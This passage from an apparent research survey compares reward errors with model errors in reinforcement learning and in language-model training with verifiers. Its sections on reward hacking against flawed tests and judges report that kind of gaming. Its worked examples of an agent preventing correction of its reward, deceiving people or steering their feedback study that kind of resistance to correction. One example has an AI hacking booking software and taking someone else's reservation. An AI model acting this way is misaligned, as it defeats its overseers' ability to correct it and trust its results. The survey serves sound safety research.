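Li and colleagues prove that the loss is close to zero if the agent is pessimistic enough and every policy that stays within the logged data and does well on the wrong reward is also nearly optimal under the true reward. The guarantee can cover a reward error of any size, because the agent does not seek out the situations that the wrong reward overvalues most. Broad data help designers find errors in a reward, as noted earlier, but a pessimistic agent with a bad reward may be safer with a narrow log of good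 behaviour. The drawback of pessimism is that an agent trained on a log of bad behaviour may behave badly even with the right reward.

They recommend routinely training agents on wrong rewards for comparison. If an agent scores 80 when trained with the true reward and 75 with a random one, most of its success comes from the logged data.

### Language models rewarded at random

The same comparison gave surprising results in language models. Developers often train a model on mathematics problems with a *verifier*, an automatic check that gives a reward of 1 for answers it accepts and 0 for the rest. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) replaced the verifier's rewards with random ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, the random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard test, by 21.4 points.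 Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that Qwen models also improved when the reward went to incorrect answers, or to any answer in the right format.

Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must come from something else. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a rule that limits how far one update can change an answer's probability. They argue that clipping favours what the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in a style like computer code, which suits these problems.

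Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* builds on this by hypothesising that training on spurious rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

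*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the first explanation, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything and mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It also doubts that the second explanation is enough, since it found gains in models outside the Qwen family. It attributes those gains to the models' initial strength.

A later experiment removed the problems as well as the correct rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens with random rewards. When an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning came before the random tokens, the model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. The result was very different without the instruction, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since the training contained no problems,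 it can't have taught the model to solve them and must have made it use abilities it already had.

On MATH-500, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did, which shows how little of a rise in score may be due to the reward. These results don't show that a wrong reward is harmless. A random reward doesn't consistently favour any behaviour, so a model has nothing to exploit however long it trains.

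### Verifiers that err at random

Real verifiers are usually right but make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* accepts a wrong answer and a *false negative* rejects a right one. If these mistakes happen at random, at rates FPR and FNR, the average reward for an answer is

FPR + J × R*, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

and R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As long as J is positive, this is just the true reward after rescaling and a constant shift, which can't change which policy is best. For instance, a verifier that gets 40 per cent of both right and wrong answers wrong has a J of 0.2. Its average reward is off by 0.4 for every answer, so the uniform bound allows a loss of up to 80 per cent of the ceiling. But a perfectly optimised agent would lose nothing.

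The errors do slow learning down. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. If p is the share of wrong answers, they found that p falls at a speed proportional to

(J/σ) × p²(1−p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When half the answers are right, the verifier with 40 per cent errors makes learning five times slower than a perfect one. If J is zero the model learns nothing, and if J is negative it learns to give wrong answers. In experiments on writing Python programs, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

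Random errors did more damage in the earlier example, where an agent chose between actions, because the error in each action's reward was fixed before the agent chose. The agent could therefore settle on an action that the proxy happened to overrate. It can't do this when a verifier makes a new random error each time.

In practice, random errors sometimes lower the final result too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 on MATH-500 after training with the rewards flipped for 40 per cent of questions, compared with 75.9 without flips and 4.8 before training. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30 per cent were flipped, which the theory doesn't predict. Another study found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points when training had a fixed length and a KL penalty. The penalty explains part of these losses, because multiplying the reward by J while leaving the penalty unchanged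 has the same effect as reducing the optimisation pressure from β to βJ, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

### Mistakes a model can learn to exploit

Many verifiers make *systematic* errors, which depend on what the answer looks like. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared these with random errors by training two language models on long sums with decimals. They could check every answer exactly, so they knew the true reward throughout. The table shows the share of new problems each model solved after training.

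| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

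Systematic false negatives did little harm. A verifier whose only errors are false negatives still rewards only correct answers, so a model that earns the full reward must be solving the problems. Even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to solve the sums in Chinese. The exception is a verifier that rejects every answer to some type of question, because the model then learns nothing about that type.

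Systematic false positives give wrong answers the same reward as right ones. With "Certainly", the model mostly kept its correct working and put the word at the front. Once every answer earned the full reward, the reward no longer favoured better answers, so the model stopped improving. With "python", the model began to write what looked like a program and then made up the program's output, so it lost the ability to solve the sums.

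To find out why the results differed, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. They recorded how often the untrained model used each phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Two of the phrases were associated with slightly worse answers, to almost the same degree, but rewarding them had opposite results. The untrained model used "reason step by" in 12.8 per cent of answers, and when the verifier rewarded that phrase, the true reward ended at 0.02. The model used "let me verify" in only 5.9 per cent of answers, and when the verifier rewarded that phrase instead, the true reward reached 0.89, because the model learned to solve the sums without using it.

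The overall error rate was therefore a poor guide to the damage. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm, probably because it trained the model to answer consistently too high or too low. The reliability of an error also mattered. When the "python" error worked only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and did almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

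Earlier work had also found false positives more harmful than false negatives in agents that follow written instructions. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) used a model of images and text to judge whether an agent had done what it was told. Agents with false-positive rewards did worse than agents that got no reward from the model, which the paper treats as the extreme case of false negatives.

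### Error rates of real verifiers

Verifiers differ in the kinds of error they make. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model checker rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. Its J was about 0.5, which would be good enough if its errors were random.

Language models often make systematic errors as judges. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against such a judge collapsed, mostly because the trained model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. Some false positives are harmless because the model never learns to produce them. For example, incomplete tests for a set of short programming tasks inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new tasks hardly changed.

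A verifier's error rate can also change as the model it checks improves. One verifier that worked without an answer key caught 68 per cent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent from a strong one. Measuring the verifier once, before training, would not have shown this drop, just as checking typical notes did not reveal the clinical auditor's worst fault.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) tested an extreme case in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but the model's true accuracy was 2.2 per cent.

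The model started with equal shares of right answers and accepted wrong ones. In a simpler simulation, the effect of training depended on this starting mix. True accuracy rose throughout training if a tenth of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell if three-tenths were wrong, and fell from the beginning if half were wrong. Accuracy can fall while acceptance rises because a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. For example, if the verifier accepts 60 per cent of answers and half of those are right, accuracy is 30 per cent. If acceptance rises to 70 per cent but only 40 per cent of accepted answers are right, accuracy drops to 28 per cent.

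Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record can reveal this problem if the only information about correctness comes from the verifier. The verifier could accept the same answers in two worlds, one where they are all correct and one where some are wrong. Every reward and update would be the same in both, so the record would not show which world it came from. A person who reads the answers can do better by using other knowledge of what is correct.

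They then added such knowledge during training by checking whether some accepted answers were actually correct. Their method makes accepted errors less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance, so correct answers must replace them. True accuracy reached 97.2 per cent when they checked every accepted answer and 95.2 per cent when they checked a quarter. A quarter was enough because the errors were all of one kind. If a verifier had many unrelated faults, checking would have to find examples of each.

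### Changes before the hacking becomes visible

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs that a model was about to start exploiting its reward. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, using an incomplete set of tests as the proxy reward and a complete set as the true reward. A program counted as reward hacking if it scored at least 80 per cent on the incomplete tests and below 10 per cent on the complete ones.

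At intervals during training, the model answered three questions about each program in a fixed set: whether the program solved the task, whether the proxy tests would accept it, and what would explain any difference. Two other language models graded the answers. The combined score is the share of hacking programs for which the model did well on all three questions.

| Training step (approximate) | What happened |
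|---|---|
| 27 | The model could often judge whether a program was correct |
| 47 | It could often predict whether the proxy would accept one |
| 100 | True pass rate peaked at 49% |
| 103 | It could often explain how a wrong program would pass |
| 124 | Combined score passed 35% |
| 164 | Hacking reached a sustained 25% of programs |

By the end of training, the model passed 86 per cent of the proxy tests but only 12 per cent of the complete ones. Its score on the complete tests had fallen by about three-quarters from its peak.

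The combined score predicted later hacking better than the current hacking rate did. Among versions of the model that hacked less than 5 per cent of the time, those with low scores still hacked about 5 per cent of the time 20 steps later, while those with high scores had reached 37 per cent. But the true pass rate began to fall about 20 steps before the combined score passed 35 per cent, so developers who could measure true reward on even a sample would have had an earlier warning.

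The researchers also switched one copy of the model to the true reward after hacking had reached 40 per cent. Hacking fell to 6 per cent within 20 steps and later to 3 per cent, but the combined score stayed at about 73 per cent. When they restored the proxy, hacking returned to 25 per cent in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time. The true reward had changed the model's behaviour without removing what it had learned about the proxy. That knowledge may explain the quick return, but the model may also have kept old habits.

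A more direct test suppressed the patterns of internal activity that went with high scores. This reduced hacking by 26 percentage points and barely affected the model's ability to program, but it also made ordinary failures more common. The experiments covered only programming tasks and a few known weaknesses in the tests, so the warning signs might differ elsewhere.

### No direct comparison of reward and model errors

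None of these experiments varies both the reward error and the error in a learned transition model on the same task to compare the losses. They therefore can't test the prediction that, over a horizon of 100 steps, a transition error can cause about 50 times as much loss as a reward error of the same size. Li and colleagues changed only the rewards, and they note that most work on robust offline learning concentrates on transition errors. The language-model experiments have no learned transition model, because the next state is the text so far plus one more token.

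Talvitie's video game experiments come closest to showing whether an error in the model or in the reward loses more value, because they combined a flawed model with different reward functions. But their purpose was to test how to make planning work, so they didn't compare the two losses directly.

In a direct test, researchers would use one simulated task and one planning method, and add errors of matched size to the reward and to the transitions. They would spread the errors evenly at first, then confine them to rarely visited states, and measure the share of attainable value lost each time. They would need to repeat the test on tasks where mistakes have lasting effects and tasks where they don't, because the theory predicts a large difference only in the first kind. Without such a test, the factor of 50 is supported by proofs and by examples built to reach the worst case.

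## Which errors experience corrects

The bounds on reward error and model error both assume that the error stays the same size, but an agent can often correct its model from experience. If the vacuum cleaner predicts that sucking will fail and the floor comes up clean, it can revise its model. If it optimises the reward for dirt collected, it predicts 1 point for sucking up the dirt it has just dumped and gets 1 point, so it never receives evidence that the reward is wrong. Reward errors may therefore do more harm in the long run, even if a model error of the same size can lose more at first.

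### Why an agent may keep a wrong reward

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make an early version of this argument in their research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They expect most intelligent agents to have a reason to get better at perceiving and modelling the world, because that helps with almost any goal. But they also expect such agents to have a reason to resist when people try to change their behaviour.

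The vacuum cleaner illustrates both kinds of error. Suppose it has the true reward but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that sucking works. Trying loses no points and is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 points in expectation, so the agent tries it and finds out whether it works. Suppose instead that it has the right model but the wrong reward, and can foresee that its designers are about to install the true one. It expects 5.26 points from sucking and dumping if it keeps the proxy, but if it accepts the true reward it will suck once and wait, which is worth only 1.00 under the proxy. The correction would lose it 4.26 points by its present reward, so it would prevent the correction if it could.

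*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a similar difficulty for a system that learns values from labelled examples. If the examples include happy people but no machines that imitate them, the system may give the machines a high rating too. It may also predict that more examples would lower this rating, and remove the part of itself that learns values to prevent this. Soares adds that designers may not notice the mistake, because anything important they left out of the training examples is probably missing from the tests too.

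An agent can resist a correction only if it can foresee and influence it. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) argues that an agent has a reason to deceive people if it pursues a goal it knows they would object to. If it wrongly believes that people want what it is doing, it has no reason to hide its behaviour, so they will have plenty of chances to correct it.

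Knowing more about people does not by itself correct an agent's reward. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would not know to leave a house of cards standing. Language models now have this kind of knowledge, but developers still train them on a reward learned from feedback and have no reliable way to turn that knowledge into the model's goal. Dragan considers asking the model a promising alternative, but the answers are not yet consistent. In one example, a model asked to explain its answer rejected a plan to make people merely think they were happy, but it approved the plan when asked for only a yes or no.

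An agent that is unsure of its reward has a reason to seek correction. Suppose the vacuum cleaner assigns equal probability to the proxy and the true reward being what people want. Without asking, it can expect at most 5 points. If it can first ask which reward is right and then follow it, it expects (5.26 + 9)/2 = 7.13 points.

This only works if the agent treats the answer as evidence about what people already want. If it counted whatever they said as correct, and could influence what they said, it would steer them towards the reward that is easier to score highly on and expect 9 points. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studies how to design agents that have no reason to manipulate the process, and finds a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warns that this class may be too restrictive.

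### Model errors that last

Experience does not correct every model error either, because the agent may never visit the situations that would reveal the error. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for each trip on which the road is clear. One route is clear 80 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, but the robot's model is right about the first and puts the second at 70 per cent. If the robot always takes the route that looks better, it never discovers the mistake and keeps losing an average of 0.1 points per trip. If the model had instead been right about the second route and put the first at 100 per cent, the robot would have used the first, found that it was often blocked, and switched. An agent that acts on its model therefore tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates, unless it sometimes tries options that look worse.

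Experience can also correct an error too late. In the earlier example of a shortcut with a 10 per cent chance of permanent breakdown, the robot would discover the risk by breaking down, after ten trips on average. An agent that learns only from a fixed log gets no new experience, so its model errors last as long as its reward errors.

### Retraining the reward

People who look at what an agent does may notice a reward error that the agent's own experience never reveals. Suppose a language model can give a good answer, with a true reward of 0, or three kinds of bad answer, each with a true reward of −1 and a starting probability of 0.001. The proxy reward is correct for the good answer but gives the bad ones 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The developers train the model with a KL penalty at β = 10, read its answers, correct the score of the most common bad one, and train again from the original model.

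| Scores corrected so far | First bad answer | Second | Third | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 11% | 2% | 4% |
| First | 0 | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| First and second | 0 | 0 | 29% | 71% |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Each round of training makes the next bad answer common enough for developers to notice, but if they stopped after the first correction, their model would still give bad answers 77 per cent of the time. In the clinical-notes experiment, one such round was enough.

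Retraining fails when people can't recognise the fault. Dragan gives the example of a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking software and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, so the feedback rewards the behaviour it should correct. Dragan also describes research on tasks with a known true reward, in which training on human feedback improved the evaluators' ratings but made actual performance worse and the model's answers harder to evaluate. More feedback from the same evaluators would probably reinforce such an error.

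### When the reward error becomes the larger one

When experience corrects the model but nobody corrects the reward, the two bounds show how long it takes before the reward error can cause the greater loss. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the reward error stays at 0.01, which allows a loss of 2 points out of 100. Suppose also that the agent has tried every action in every state n times and that its transition error is 0.5/√n, roughly the sampling error for an action with two equally likely outcomes.

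| Observations of each action in each state | Transition error | Bound for model error | Bound for reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | over 100 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 66 | 2 |
| 1 million | 0.0005 | 9.4 | 2 |
| 24 million | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 100 million | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 2 |

The bounds cross at about 24 million observations. In general, with ε_R for the reward error and ε_T for the transition error, they are equal when

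ε_T = ε_R(1−γ) / (γ(1−ε_R))

With γ = 0.9, the loss from the wrong reward overtakes the loss from an ordinary model error at about 200,000 observations. If γ stays at 0.99, this also happens at about 200,000 observations when the reward error is 0.1, but at only 2,450 when it is 0.5. The loss from a badly wrong reward therefore becomes the larger of the two quite early, while the loss from a slightly wrong one may not do so within the agent's lifetime.

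These figures depend heavily on how fast the model improves. Jamieson's sharper analysis of sampling error suggests that the agent might need only about a hundredth as many observations when γ = 0.99, ignoring constants and logarithms. But if transition errors shrank as slowly as the next-state errors in Timor and colleagues' synthetic environment, reducing one from 0.01 to 0.0001 would take about 10³⁵ times as much data, so in practice the reward error would never cause as much loss as the transition errors.

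### Agents that can change themselves

Tětek and colleagues prove that a slightly wrong reward or model does not lead an agent to rewrite its own policy into worse and worse ones, provided the agent optimises perfectly. Such an agent judges every change to itself by the reward and model it already has, and rejects any that look worse. At any later time, the limit on its possible loss is the same as if it could not modify itself. Because it judges changes this way, it also has no reason to replace the wrong reward with the right one.

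An imperfect optimiser can get much worse. Suppose its plan at the start falls short of the best by at most ε points. A loss of δ points that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, so the agent may accept a change to itself that later loses as much as

ε/γ^(t−1)

up to the ceiling of 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 1 point at first, 2.7 points after 100 steps and 7.5 after 200. For example, the agent might adopt a rule that makes it do nothing useful from step 460 onwards. From that moment it loses all 100 points available, but seen from the start the loss is only 0.99 points, which is within its tolerance.

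If the discount factor reflects what people want, they would not mind this either, because they care very little about step 460. Tětek and his co-authors think the result matters because designers often discount the future only to make planning easier, even though they care about the long run. The growth is also faster with a shorter horizon. With γ = 0.9 and a starting tolerance of 1 per cent of the ceiling, the agent could lose everything from step 45.

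The proof assumes that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it, so it describes the worst case rather than what such agents usually do. It also assumes fixed limits on the reward and model errors. It therefore shows that the guarantees for these errors do not weaken with time, but it does not show that the errors disappear.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

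Reward errors and model errors are harder to separate when the agent infers the reward by watching people, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. To do this, the agent needs a model of how people's wishes lead to their actions. A common model assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they take better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the error in the agent's model of people becomes an error in its reward.

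Steinhardt and Evans give several examples in a post for the AI Alignment Forum. Someone walks to a café that has already closed, and a system that assumes people know everything concludes that they wanted a walk. Someone takes a drug widely known not to work. They may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. A system that doesn't allow for forgetting may conclude that someone who keeps resetting their passwords enjoys doing so.

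More data can even make the conclusion worse. In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last one. A system that models her as rational apart from random mistakes assigns a higher probability, with each day of delay, to her not caring about the paper. After six days that probability is very high. When she writes the paper, the system attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns roughly to its original estimate. A system that allows for people giving too much weight to the present never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

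A wrong reward can still predict most of a person's actions correctly. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring work correctly predicts their actions on 99 of the 100 days. A theory that includes the goal could be less accurate if it got a few details of their plan wrong, so a system that selects theories by predictive accuracy might choose the wrong one.

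*Human irrationality* (2021) compared systems that knew how a simulated person was irrational with systems that always assumed noisy rationality. The wrong assumption impaired inference far more than switching from one kind of irrationality to another did. In one case, the person looked no more than four steps ahead and so noticed only the nearer of two rewards. The system that assumed noisy rationality took the person's behaviour as evidence that the further reward was not worth much more.

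### How accurate the model of people must be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that the inferred reward can be very wrong even when the system's model of a person is arbitrarily close to the truth in every state, measured by KL divergence. The squared error in the reward's parameters can exceed half the largest value possible, even if the data contain only the person's most likely actions.

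The proof uses continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. The exact angles in the data make up a negligible share of all possible angles, so changing how likely the person is to choose them hardly affects the KL divergence. But the inference uses only those angles, so it can change completely. Hong and his co-authors consider this unlikely in practice, because the person would have to be biased on exactly the actions in the data.

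The optimistic result rules out such spikes by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising one of the reward's parameters makes an action less attractive to the person, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate should never make them choose vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters θ̂ then satisfies

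E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where θ* are the true parameters. The average is over the states the person visits, and c measures how sharply the log-probability of their actions curves as the parameters change. With c = 4 and an average divergence of 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.1. Dividing the divergence by four would halve that limit.

But a small misunderstanding of the person may allow a large divergence. If the system is wrong about the transition probabilities the person has in mind, and Δ is the largest sum of absolute differences in any state, the divergence is at most

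2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × Δ/(1−γ)²

The limit contains the effective horizon squared, as in the simulation lemma. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and a transition error of 0.01 (Δ = 0.02), it is 1,600, which is far too large to be useful. A similar formula applies when people discount the future more steeply than the system assumes.

Experiments gave better results than these limits suggest. The tests used small grids, with simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future, and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Ten real people also played Lunar Lander, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the system's model of these players moved from near-perfect play towards what they really did, its estimate of the reward improved, and small errors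 in the model never led to terrible estimates. But the system had to infer only one number in each test, such as the position of the landing pad, so a wrong reward had little chance of fitting the data.

### Why a small error can change everything

Skalse and Abate reach much more pessimistic conclusions by allowing many more possible rewards. In the framework they introduced in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the system eventually learns the person's policy exactly and then chooses a reward that would produce it under the assumed model. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore cannot correct any error that remains.

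Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the remaining error with a STARC distance, scaled so that 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 the opposite ranking. They prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can move the inferred reward by a distance of almost 1. This happens because people with weak preferences act almost at random, whichever option they prefer. For example, a noisily rational person who values one option 0.02 more than another might choose it 50.5 per cent of the time. With the opposite preference they would choose it 49.5 per cent of the time, so a shift of one percentage point reverses the conclusion. The raw loss would be small if the person were almost indifferent, but it could be large if they cared a great deal and didn't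 understand the options, like a patient choosing between unfamiliar treatments.

Two further theorems concern the discount factor and the transition probabilities. If the system is even slightly wrong about either, it can infer a reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, which is about the distance between two unrelated rewards.

The three-room robot shows how this can happen. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.90 but the system assumes 0.91. Potential-based shaping with a factor of 0.91 doesn't change the behaviour the system predicts, so the system can add any such shaping to the inferred reward and fit the data equally well. If the shaping gives the corridor a potential of 1,000 and the other rooms zero, it cancels at 0.91 but at 0.90 leaves an extra 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points for every step that ends in the corridor. A robot that optimises this reward with the correct discount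 factor will stay in the corridor forever, because the workshop gives only 1 point per step.

A wrong transition probability has a similar effect. Suppose the system believes an action leads to two states with equal probability, and a reward adds 1,000 points in one and subtracts 1,000 in the other, so the two cancel on average. If the probabilities are really 51 and 49 per cent, the action gains 20 points that nobody intended. The system can therefore turn a small error about the world into a large error in the reward, while the reward still explains the person's behaviour perfectly.

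Misjudging how noisy the person's choices are does much less harm. Under noisy rationality, this mistake only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the numerical gap between rewards, for leaving strong log-concavity mostly unexamined and for assuming that only one reward fits the data best. That last assumption explains much of the disagreement, because the corridor example relies on many rewards fitting equally well. The theorems also show only that an algorithm could choose a potential of 1,000, and an ordinary algorithm that preferred simpler rewards might avoid it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of rewards may help, but the restricted set must still contain the true one.

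A system can't learn both the reward and the model of the person from the same behaviour just by preferring the simplest combination, according to a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that Skalse and Abate cite. Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of evidence. In Alice's case, a system could ask her whether the paper matters to her, since watching her put it off for nine days would not reveal that.
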